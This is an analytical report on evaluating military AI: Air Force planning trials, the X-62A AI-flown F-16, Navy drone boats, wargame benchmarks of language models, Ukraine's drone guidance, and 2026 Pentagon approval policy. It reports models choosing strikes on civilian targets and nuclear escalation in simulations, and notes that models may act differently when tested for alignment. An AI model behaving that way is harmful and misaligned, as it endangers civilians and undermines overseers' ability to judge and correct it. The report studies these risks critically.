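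In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions in a larger trial called MASH. A captain reported that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now finish five or six in that time. The official account, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley), gives no error rate. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still "ongoing" (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

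Errors matter more when tools are chained, because each tool builds on the previous one's output. If three tools were each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, only 73 per cent of plans would be right at every step. The Air Force's framework has 13 steps between raw information and an executable plan, one of which is drafting courses of action. If all 13 were automated and each were right 97 per cent of the time, the chain would produce a sound plan about two-thirds of the time under the same assumptions.

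*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes another DASH, in July 2026, which asked teams for tools that recommend actions against targets and draft plans quickly. Researchers compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' software, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenarios. This was a good opportunity to count plans that broke the new rules. Henley reports that the data support the value of human-machine teams but gives neither that count nor figures for speed or validity. For the series as a whole, outsiders have only summary figures from press releases and interviews, which they cannot check against the underlying data.

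### An AI pilot with two people aboard

In air experiments, software has taken over more of the pilot's work. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, to test AI in close-range dogfights. The AI flew the X-62A through its manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard could switch the AI off at any time. The trial mainly tested whether the AI could fight within the safety rules that human pilots follow in training.

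DARPA and the Air Force announced in April 2024 that the programme had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights. They did not say who won. In an earlier DARPA contest, in 2020, an AI had beaten an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but it had perfect information about its opponent's position and took head-on gun shots that training rules forbid. Real flight removed both advantages, so leaving out the score is a significant omission.

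The X-62A flights show that an AI can fly a fighter aggressively near another aircraft, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail. By the rule of three, even 21 flights without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above about one in seven. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the test series, so the first and last flights tested different versions. The X-62A fired no weapons, and the AI did not have to decide whether the other aircraft was hostile.

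The safety pilots held back, but pilots do not always give an AI that much time. The War Zone reports that in DARPA tests some years ago, at least one pilot switched off a cockpit assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. To learn whether either decision was right, researchers would have to work out what the AI would have done next.

### Drone boats and a planning system

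The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to test uncrewed craft and AI at sea with the people who would use them. Its drone boats took over some of the surveillance of the Gulf. They patrolled with cameras and other sensors, software flagged unusual activity, and sailors decided whether to send a crewed ship. In early 2022 the task force took part in an exercise with more than 80 uncrewed systems from ten countries. In October 2023 a drone boat launched live munitions at a target boat after a human operator ashore decided to engage.

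The Navy's announcements mostly report numbers of craft, time at sea and successful demonstrations. They do not compare a stretch of water patrolled by drone boats with a similar one patrolled only by ships, or give the share of alerts that proved false. The task force's strength as an experimental unit was that it worked in contested waters, where its drones faced interference that a contractor on a test range would probably not have thought to simulate. Iranian ships seized some of its sail-powered drones in two incidents in 2022 and released them after US forces arrived.

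In March 2025 the Pentagon awarded Thunderforge, a project to delegate some headquarters work to machines, to a team that includes Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), it uses language models to draft operation plans and orders and to run automated wargames of them, first for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The design is supposed to include human oversight. Published accounts give no results, so it is impossible to say whether the system's plans are better than a staff's or how many bad ones the planners reject. The closest public evidence comes from studies that put ordinary commercial language models in simulated wars.

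### Language models in simulated wars

Drinkall's benchmark tested whether models would choose unlawful targets. Six invented countries, all run by the same model, fought an air war over 14 turns. On each turn a country could take three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the listed strikes were on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Five more were on "dual-use" targets, such as a power station, which serve both civilians and the military. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

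| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each strike on a civilian or dual-use target carried an estimate of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A short test would have missed this increase, which matters for planning tools that refine a plan over many rounds. The estimates are based on only three past attacks for each type of target, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths.

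In each simulation, six countries took three actions per turn over 14 turns, making 252 choices in total. A program choosing at random would have hit about 42 civilian targets, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. But a commander would not accept three attacks on hospitals or camps, even if the other 249 choices were lawful. Drinkall acknowledges that half of the options were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and that the study has no human baseline. The study also tested models acting alone, so the results do not show how many of the strikes a legal adviser would have stopped.

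Newer models have superseded all three. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested later versions from the same developers (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick), along with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four Chinese models. The American developers have since released newer models. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the field, but it also released the scenarios and answers for others to check.

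Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about crises in which a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. In those crises, the share of answers in which language models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but also chose not to escalate most often, at 58 per cent, so an average would not show how widely its advice varied.

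The models often gave different answers to the same question. The researchers put every prompt to every model five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its most common answer 84 per cent of the time would produce five matching answers about as often. A staff officer who consulted such a model once could not tell whether the answer was its usual one. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models. The prompts had no correct answers, so the benchmark measures how consistent the models are and how they differ, not the quality of their judgment.

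In other simulations, the models act over several turns. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated at first, and that most showed violent or nuclear escalation in rare runs. Xu and colleagues found much the same in 12 later models, though these have also been superseded. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had frontier models lead opposing states through a nuclear crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield, and models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

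Most of these studies lack a human comparison, but Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis scenario to language models and national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. A more cautious answer might have prevented a war or lost Taiwan, so the result does not show that the experts were right.

The percentages in these studies don't measure the chance that a military system would start a war, because a force might retrain the model, restrict its options and have officers check its output. Models are also known to act differently under test, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) examines how this may also affect their judgments about war. The studies still give a buyer good reason to ask each supplier for results from many runs of the same scenarios before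 choosing a model.

### Learning from Ukraine's drones

In Ukraine, units try new drones on real targets and often report faults directly to the manufacturer, which can change the software within days or weeks. Units and manufacturers have to work fast because Russian jamming also changes. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that a satellite-guided artillery shell hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6 per cent of the time after six weeks.

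The machine most often takes over the last part of a drone's flight. The operator flies towards a target, such as a lorry, marks it on the video and lets the software steer the final few hundred metres, where hills and jamming tend to cut the radio link. The operator still chooses the target but can no longer break off the attack at the last moment, for instance if a civilian car pulls in front of the lorry. The tracking software can also lose the lorry behind trees or lock on to something similar next to it.

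Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. Russian jamming makes a large benefit plausible, but how large is less certain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated in the same year that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 per cent did reach them. Depending on which figures are used, the improvement could range from less than double (40 to 70 per cent) to eightfold (10 to 80 per cent).

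Combat data cannot easily show whether guidance software improves hit rates, because nobody has assigned the guided drones at random. Suppose skilled units hit with 40 per cent of their drones and new units with 15 per cent. If the army gives the software to the skilled units first, guided drones will appear to have a hit rate 25 percentage points higher than unguided ones, even if the software does nothing. Operators may also save the guided drones for easy targets in clear weather. The success rate also depends on whether analysts count from launch or from attack. If 100 drones take off, 40 get close enough to attack and 30 hit, the rate is 30 per cent of launches or 75 per cent of attacks.

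Ukraine collects an enormous amount of video. Under a government scheme, units earn points for strikes they can prove with footage, and they exchange the points for more drones and other equipment. Officials can quickly see which weapons are destroying Russian vehicles. But because the scheme rewards successes, units have much less reason to submit footage of mistakes, such as a strike on a civilian van.

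Wrongful strikes are therefore the hardest outcome to count. United Nations monitors attributed at least 395 civilian deaths between February 2022 and April 2025 to short-range drones, most of them in territory that Ukraine controlled. That figure includes deaths from drones that people steered all the way, and some attacks may have been deliberate. Investigators can seldom tell from a few pieces of wreckage whether a pilot or software controlled the final approach, and they often cannot reach sites near the front line. Issuing guidance kits by lottery, like the anti-drone batteries, would help only if every unit also had to submit video of every launch, including failures.

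### What the trials count and what they leave out

The trials provide their strongest evidence on speed and output, which evaluators can time and count without judging the result. The table shows the evidence from public accounts on three harder questions.

| Evidence | Did people catch the machine's errors? | Were the choices lawful? | Can outsiders tell who decided what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH series | No published count. | Rules of engagement featured in some scenarios, but no scores are public. | No published test of the records. |
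| X-62A | Safety pilots did not need to intervene in the dogfights. | The AI had to follow training rules. It made no decisions about hostile intent. | Officials said when the AI was flying, but released no logs. |
| Task Force 59 | No published rate of false alerts. | No published assessment. | A person ashore decided to fire in the 2023 demonstration. |
| Language-model simulations | Mostly no human reviewers took part. | Drinkall counted strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. | The models chose alone, so the question did not arise. |
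| Ukraine's drones | No reliable public count. | Monitors count civilian deaths, not errors by type of guidance. | Video may show the hit without showing who or what steered. |

*WARBENCH* (2026) finds that researchers judge language-model tools for military planning mainly by tactical success. It warns that software built to maximise enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat old mistakes about attrition, and argues for also testing whether the tools respect legal and ethical limits. A plan can score well on tactics because it ignores the danger to a hospital. To detect such failures, military lawyers would have to grade plans without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them.

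The DASH trials could fill some of these gaps with fairly little extra effort, because they already have baseline runs, researchers who measure workload, and veteran officers who write the scenarios. The officers could plant faulty plans, such as using an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, and investigators could try to reconstruct the decisions from the logs, as in the model experiment. In July 2026 the developers could watch figures on the crews' performance during the runs and use them to improve their tools. If those figures included the number of faulty plans the crews accepted, the developers would have a reason to reduce that number too.

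## Who decides that the evidence is enough

However good the figures from a trial are, someone has to judge whether they justify giving a machine more authority. An armed force can widen that authority in stages, require particular evidence before each stage, and agree beforehand what would make it return to an earlier stage.

### Four stages for a drone-defence battery

The battery from the earlier examples could start by running silently. The machine labels contacts and records what it would have fired at, while the crew defends the airfield without seeing its output. In the second stage, the machine displays its labels and a recommended launcher as advice, and the crew does the rest. In the third, it prepares each shot and fires when the operator approves by pressing a button. Finally, it acts alone within narrow limits, such as a small zone that stays active for 20 minutes at a time.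 The table is illustrative and does not show any force's actual procedure.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Sign that should move it back | Who signs the move forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs silently | Correct labels on thousands of real contacts, and on drones that an opposing team flies in darkness, fog and jamming. | A wrong label that the engineers cannot explain sends the machine back to them. | The head of a test team outside the programme. |
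| Advises | Crews with the advice make fewer errors than crews without it, and catch most planted faults. | Crews catch fewer planted faults than they did in the first weeks. | The air-defence commander, who answers for the crews' shots. |
| Acts with approval | Operators stop bad shots in time, the logs show who decided what, and some attacks come too fast for approval. | Operators approve nearly everything within a second or two. | The senior reviewers under the US directive or, if the weapon is exempt, the commander of the theatre. |
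| Acts alone within limits | A record long enough to support a larger zone or a longer period. | More wrong engagements than the agreed number, a new enemy trick, or missing logs. | The same official again, for each widening. |

Silent running adds no danger and produces a lot of data. An airfield with 200 harmless contacts a day yields 3,000 in 15 days. If the machine labelled none of them hostile, the rule of three would put its rate of this error below one in 1,000, though the evidence is weaker if the same police drone accounted for 50 contacts every day. In peacetime the 15 days may pass without a hostile drone, in which case only the opposing team's flights can show what the machine misses.

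Silent running does not test how a crew will behave once the labels are visible, because automation bias becomes possible only at that stage.

Before the last stage, the force should also show that it needs to let the machine fire without approval. If crews who approve each shot stop nearly every attack, the force has little reason to drop approval, even if the machine is flawless. Some navies concluded decades ago that they needed to drop it. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz described the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, in an interview with Schneider. If too many missiles are approaching, an operator can switch the gun to automatic, and it then finds and hits them by itself.

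People can explain away a vague warning sign, so the force should define it in numbers in advance. Suppose the official who signed accepted one wrong engagement in 1,000, and the battery has since made 500 engagements by itself. If the true error rate is still one in 1,000, a rule of withdrawing the battery's authority after the third error has about a 1.4 per cent chance of producing a false alarm. If the true rate has risen to one in 100, the same rule has about an 88 per cent chance of leading to withdrawal. Withdrawing authority after the second error would raise that chance to 96 per cent, but would also raise the chance of a false alarm to 9 per cent. Since each error may mean firing on a friendly aircraft, an official could reasonably choose the stricter rule.

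Any crew chief should be able to move the machine back to an earlier stage at once, but only the official who signed should be able to restore its authority. Crews also need regular practice at the earlier stages. If they have not approved a shot themselves for a year, the force cannot safely return to those stages, even when there are clear signs that it should.

After a software update, someone has to decide again whether the evidence is enough. Engineers can run the new version overnight on sensor data from the silent stage to see whether its labels have improved. This test doesn't show how the crew will react to the new version's mistakes, so the battery should spend some time at a lower stage after any large change.

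### What the Pentagon ordered in 2026

US practice in 2026 contains parts of such a scheme, but the Pentagon's main aim has been to save time. In January the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in which Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy does not mention the directive on autonomous weapons, but that directive is departmental policy, so the board might in principle be able to waive the directive's senior reviews.

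The strategy also calls for the newest commercial AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. That would leave little time to run a model silently, let alone to study how officers respond to its advice. Hegseth wants to measure success by "continuous field experimentation", with feedback in days. The measures he ordered cover deployment speed, how much people use the systems and their effect on missions. But he also told the department's chief AI office to write criteria for robust experimentation, which could include a count of wrong decisions.

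The counter-drone memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September applies the same thinking to one kind of equipment. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, lists the memorandum's principles. Every approval hurdle gets a responsible owner and a deadline. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and officials must accept another service's existing test results. If tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. A delivery counts as a success only once trained operators can use the system lawfully and safely.

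An interim approval resembles a stage in that the official can attach conditions and an end date. But as ExecutiveGov describes it, operators use the system while officials complete the longer-term documentation. In a staged scheme, officials would use that period to gather new evidence, and everyone would know which result would end the approval. Interim approvals may also be the main safeguard for some of these weapons, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases against objects.

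Hegseth issued a "corrected copy", dated 5 November, of the counter-drone guidance. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that components now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel, and that the corrected copy omits a line about that deputy's help with fielding reviews. Officials must still record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. None of the reported changes affects interim approvals.

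Owen West and Max Strasiser lead Project Agincourt, the office preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. They wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it drops, according to MeriTalk. They added that no system would be "declared ready on paper". This is a better standard than a manufacturer's demonstration, and it would also end programmes that continue only out of habit.

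But the promise concerns which equipment to buy, and a drone can win a competition without anyone learning whether it should need human approval before it fires. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines for guidance to the forces, career fields, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander by 7 January. None of these depends on a test result. The National Law Review notes that the president could create the command under existing law, although the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander.

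### Delay as a risk

Hegseth's supporters can point to a real bias in the old system, in which officials seldom had to answer for deaths caused by delay. Recording delays makes that harm visible. Repeated reviews are also wasteful, since a second service learns little from checking the same system for the same use. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reports that the task force's spokesman, Lt. Col. Adam Scher, said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

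According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth argues that the war in Ukraine shows that no single type of drone wins wars and that a system built to adapt matters most. If that is right, a force that takes a year to approve each version of a drone will always be using drones designed for the previous year's threats.

The memorandum risks replacing a bias toward refusal with a bias toward approval. An approver who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, while ExecutiveGov mentions no matching duty for an approver who agrees. Someone with 40 requests to review will notice that agreeing is less work. "Manageable" is also a loose standard, because nearly any risk is manageable if one assumes that the crew will notice the problem in time. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, complained in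 September that agencies had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

Weighing the harm from delay against the danger of a hidden fault requires an estimate of both. Suppose a new counter-drone weapon would save one life every ten weeks at a base near an airport. Delaying it six weeks for a test would then lead to 0.6 more deaths on average. If there is one chance in 20 that the weapon has a fault that will bring down an aircraft carrying 20 people, a test that is certain to find the fault prevents one death on average and is worth the wait. If the chance is one in 50, the test prevents only 0.4 deaths on average, and the base should have the weapon now. These figures are invented, and in practice the chance of a hidden fault is the hardest to estimate, because much of the purpose of testing is to estimate it.

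The commander may also have a better option than waiting or going ahead without limits. If the airport closes from midnight to 5 a.m., the base could use the weapon only during those hours while testing continues. An interim approval with that condition would give the base part of the benefit and avoid nearly all of the danger to airliners. So the memorandum's method can work well if approvers write conditions that address the particular risk and somebody checks that the base follows them.

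### Ten projects under review

On 14 October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare outside look at how Pentagon AI projects handle such checks. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and software agents.

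GAO compared them with six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo, on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a National Public Radio report.

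The figure of six is the least worrying of these, since looking for risks is part of following the tenets. The other four may have had safe projects or may not have looked. The three "don't know" answers matter more for delegation. A team that does not monitor a system in use will not see signs that the system should lose authority, so the team can widen delegation but has no sound basis for reversing it.

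The department's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April. A council where officials could compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of the ten components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period.

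The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being reorganised.

GAO's survey is good evidence that such gaps exist but very weak evidence of how common they are, because ten projects are too few to describe the other 368. GAO also selected the projects rather than drawing them at random, so their answers can't be used to estimate a rate for all projects. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Some of the projects were at an early stage, when a team may not yet have planned its monitoring. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that most of the officials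 reported at least initial steps to apply the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, which does not bind teams as a formal instruction would.

### Why the judge should stand outside the programme

A programme manager knows the machine better than almost anyone and wants to see it in service. Even an honest manager who believes in the product will find good reasons why the fog on test day was unusual and ask for another try. If an unsafe battery has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A judge who sees all five results will probably reject the battery, but is unlikely to do so after receiving only the successful report.

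Congress responded to this worry in 1983 by creating the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, and major weapons cannot go into full production until the director has reported on how they performed in realistic trials. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found that some of the office's work was redundant, non-essential or not required by law, and that it slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

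The charge of redundancy has some basis, because the services' own operational test agencies run most of the trials, while the office mainly approves their plans and writes its own assessment of the results. But an Army tester works for the service that wants the weapon, so an assessment from someone outside that service is useful. The office oversees smaller programmes, such as many cheap drones, only if the director adds them, and with half the staff the director can probably add fewer.

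A year later, a Department of War memorandum of 29 June, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), also concentrated authority by putting one official in charge of buying most small drones, uncrewed vehicles, counter-drone weapons and autonomy software. The same official sets their safety certification standards, decides when they are ready for mass production, oversees their operational tests and can halt their fielding. West now runs this office as well as Project Agincourt.

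This arrangement makes it clear who is accountable. If a drone that West's office bought and cleared kills the wrong people, the office cannot blame a separate test bureaucracy, and a manager with the power to halt fielding can act within a day. But he would have to stop a programme when his own success is measured by its speed. The Pentagon's wider structure does little to correct this. A joint task force is to handle the operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems, according to the National Law Review. Three of the four officials who review new autonomous weapons under the directive also sit on the board that gives West's office direction. The deputy secretary, who can waive those reviews, chairs the board.

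Outside judges have faults too, since they may know less about the machine and seldom share the danger that makes a crew impatient. One answer is to separate two questions that are usually settled in one approval. An independent tester would state what the evidence shows, including every failed attempt, and a commander would decide whether it is enough for the threat at hand. A commander who proceeded despite the tester's findings would have to give written reasons, just as the counter-drone memorandum requires of an official who refuses. The tester would also need the power to make developers answer, so that they cannot leave known faults unfixed, as they did with the Patriot.

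### Learning where civilians live

Some faults appear only in real use, so any scheme eventually exposes people to them without their consent. Medical researchers normally need informed consent from their subjects, but a battery commander cannot get it from everyone who lives under the flight path.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, argues that introducing a new technology into society is an experiment, because nobody can know all of its effects beforehand. He lists 16 conditions for doing this responsibly. Four of them replace individual consent: the people affected should know about the experiment, be able to influence it and be able to withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it.

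An American town next to a base could come close to meeting these four conditions. The base could announce the trial and hold a public meeting, elected officials could approve the hours, and residents could complain to someone with the power to stop it. Withdrawing would be harder, since it might mean moving house. In a foreign war zone, people living under the drone have no vote in the country that launched it, cannot leave safely, and will rarely know that the weapon is new.

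An officer could object that war always imposes risks on civilians without their consent. The law of war requires the attacker to take feasible precautions, whether or not the civilians agree. If the new drone is likely to kill fewer civilians than the artillery it replaces, they would presumably choose the drone if asked. This argument is strong when good evidence from ranges and simulators supports the comparison, but it is circular when the force is using the drone in combat to find out whether the comparison is true.

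Van de Poel's other conditions are easier to meet in war, and they matter more where consent is impossible. One is that the experimenters should have no other reasonable way to learn what they want to know. In the earlier example of the drone that destroyed an ambulance, testers had already seen the software confuse vans with personnel carriers at dusk, and they could have measured that fault on a range with a few old vans. A commander who let the drone attack over a town at dusk could not defend the deaths by saying they were necessary to learn about the fault.

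He also wants experimenters to contain the risks, increase the scale gradually, monitor the results, and be able and willing to stop. The four stages meet these conditions for a battery if the monitoring covers harm on the ground as well as hits on the target. Friendly losses are usually discovered because the unit knows who is missing, but civilian deaths may go unnoticed, especially after cuts like the Pentagon's to its civilian-harm teams.

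Van de Poel's list includes compensation where harm is irreversible. Courts rarely provide it for combat deaths, but before the first launch of a field trial, a force could set money aside and name an official to receive claims. The list also includes a fair distribution of risks and benefits, which is harder to achieve. If an army tests and refines a drone over foreign villages and later uses it to protect its own cities, the villagers bear the early risk while other people get most of the safety. Better monitoring would reduce the villagers' risk, but the distribution would still be unfair.
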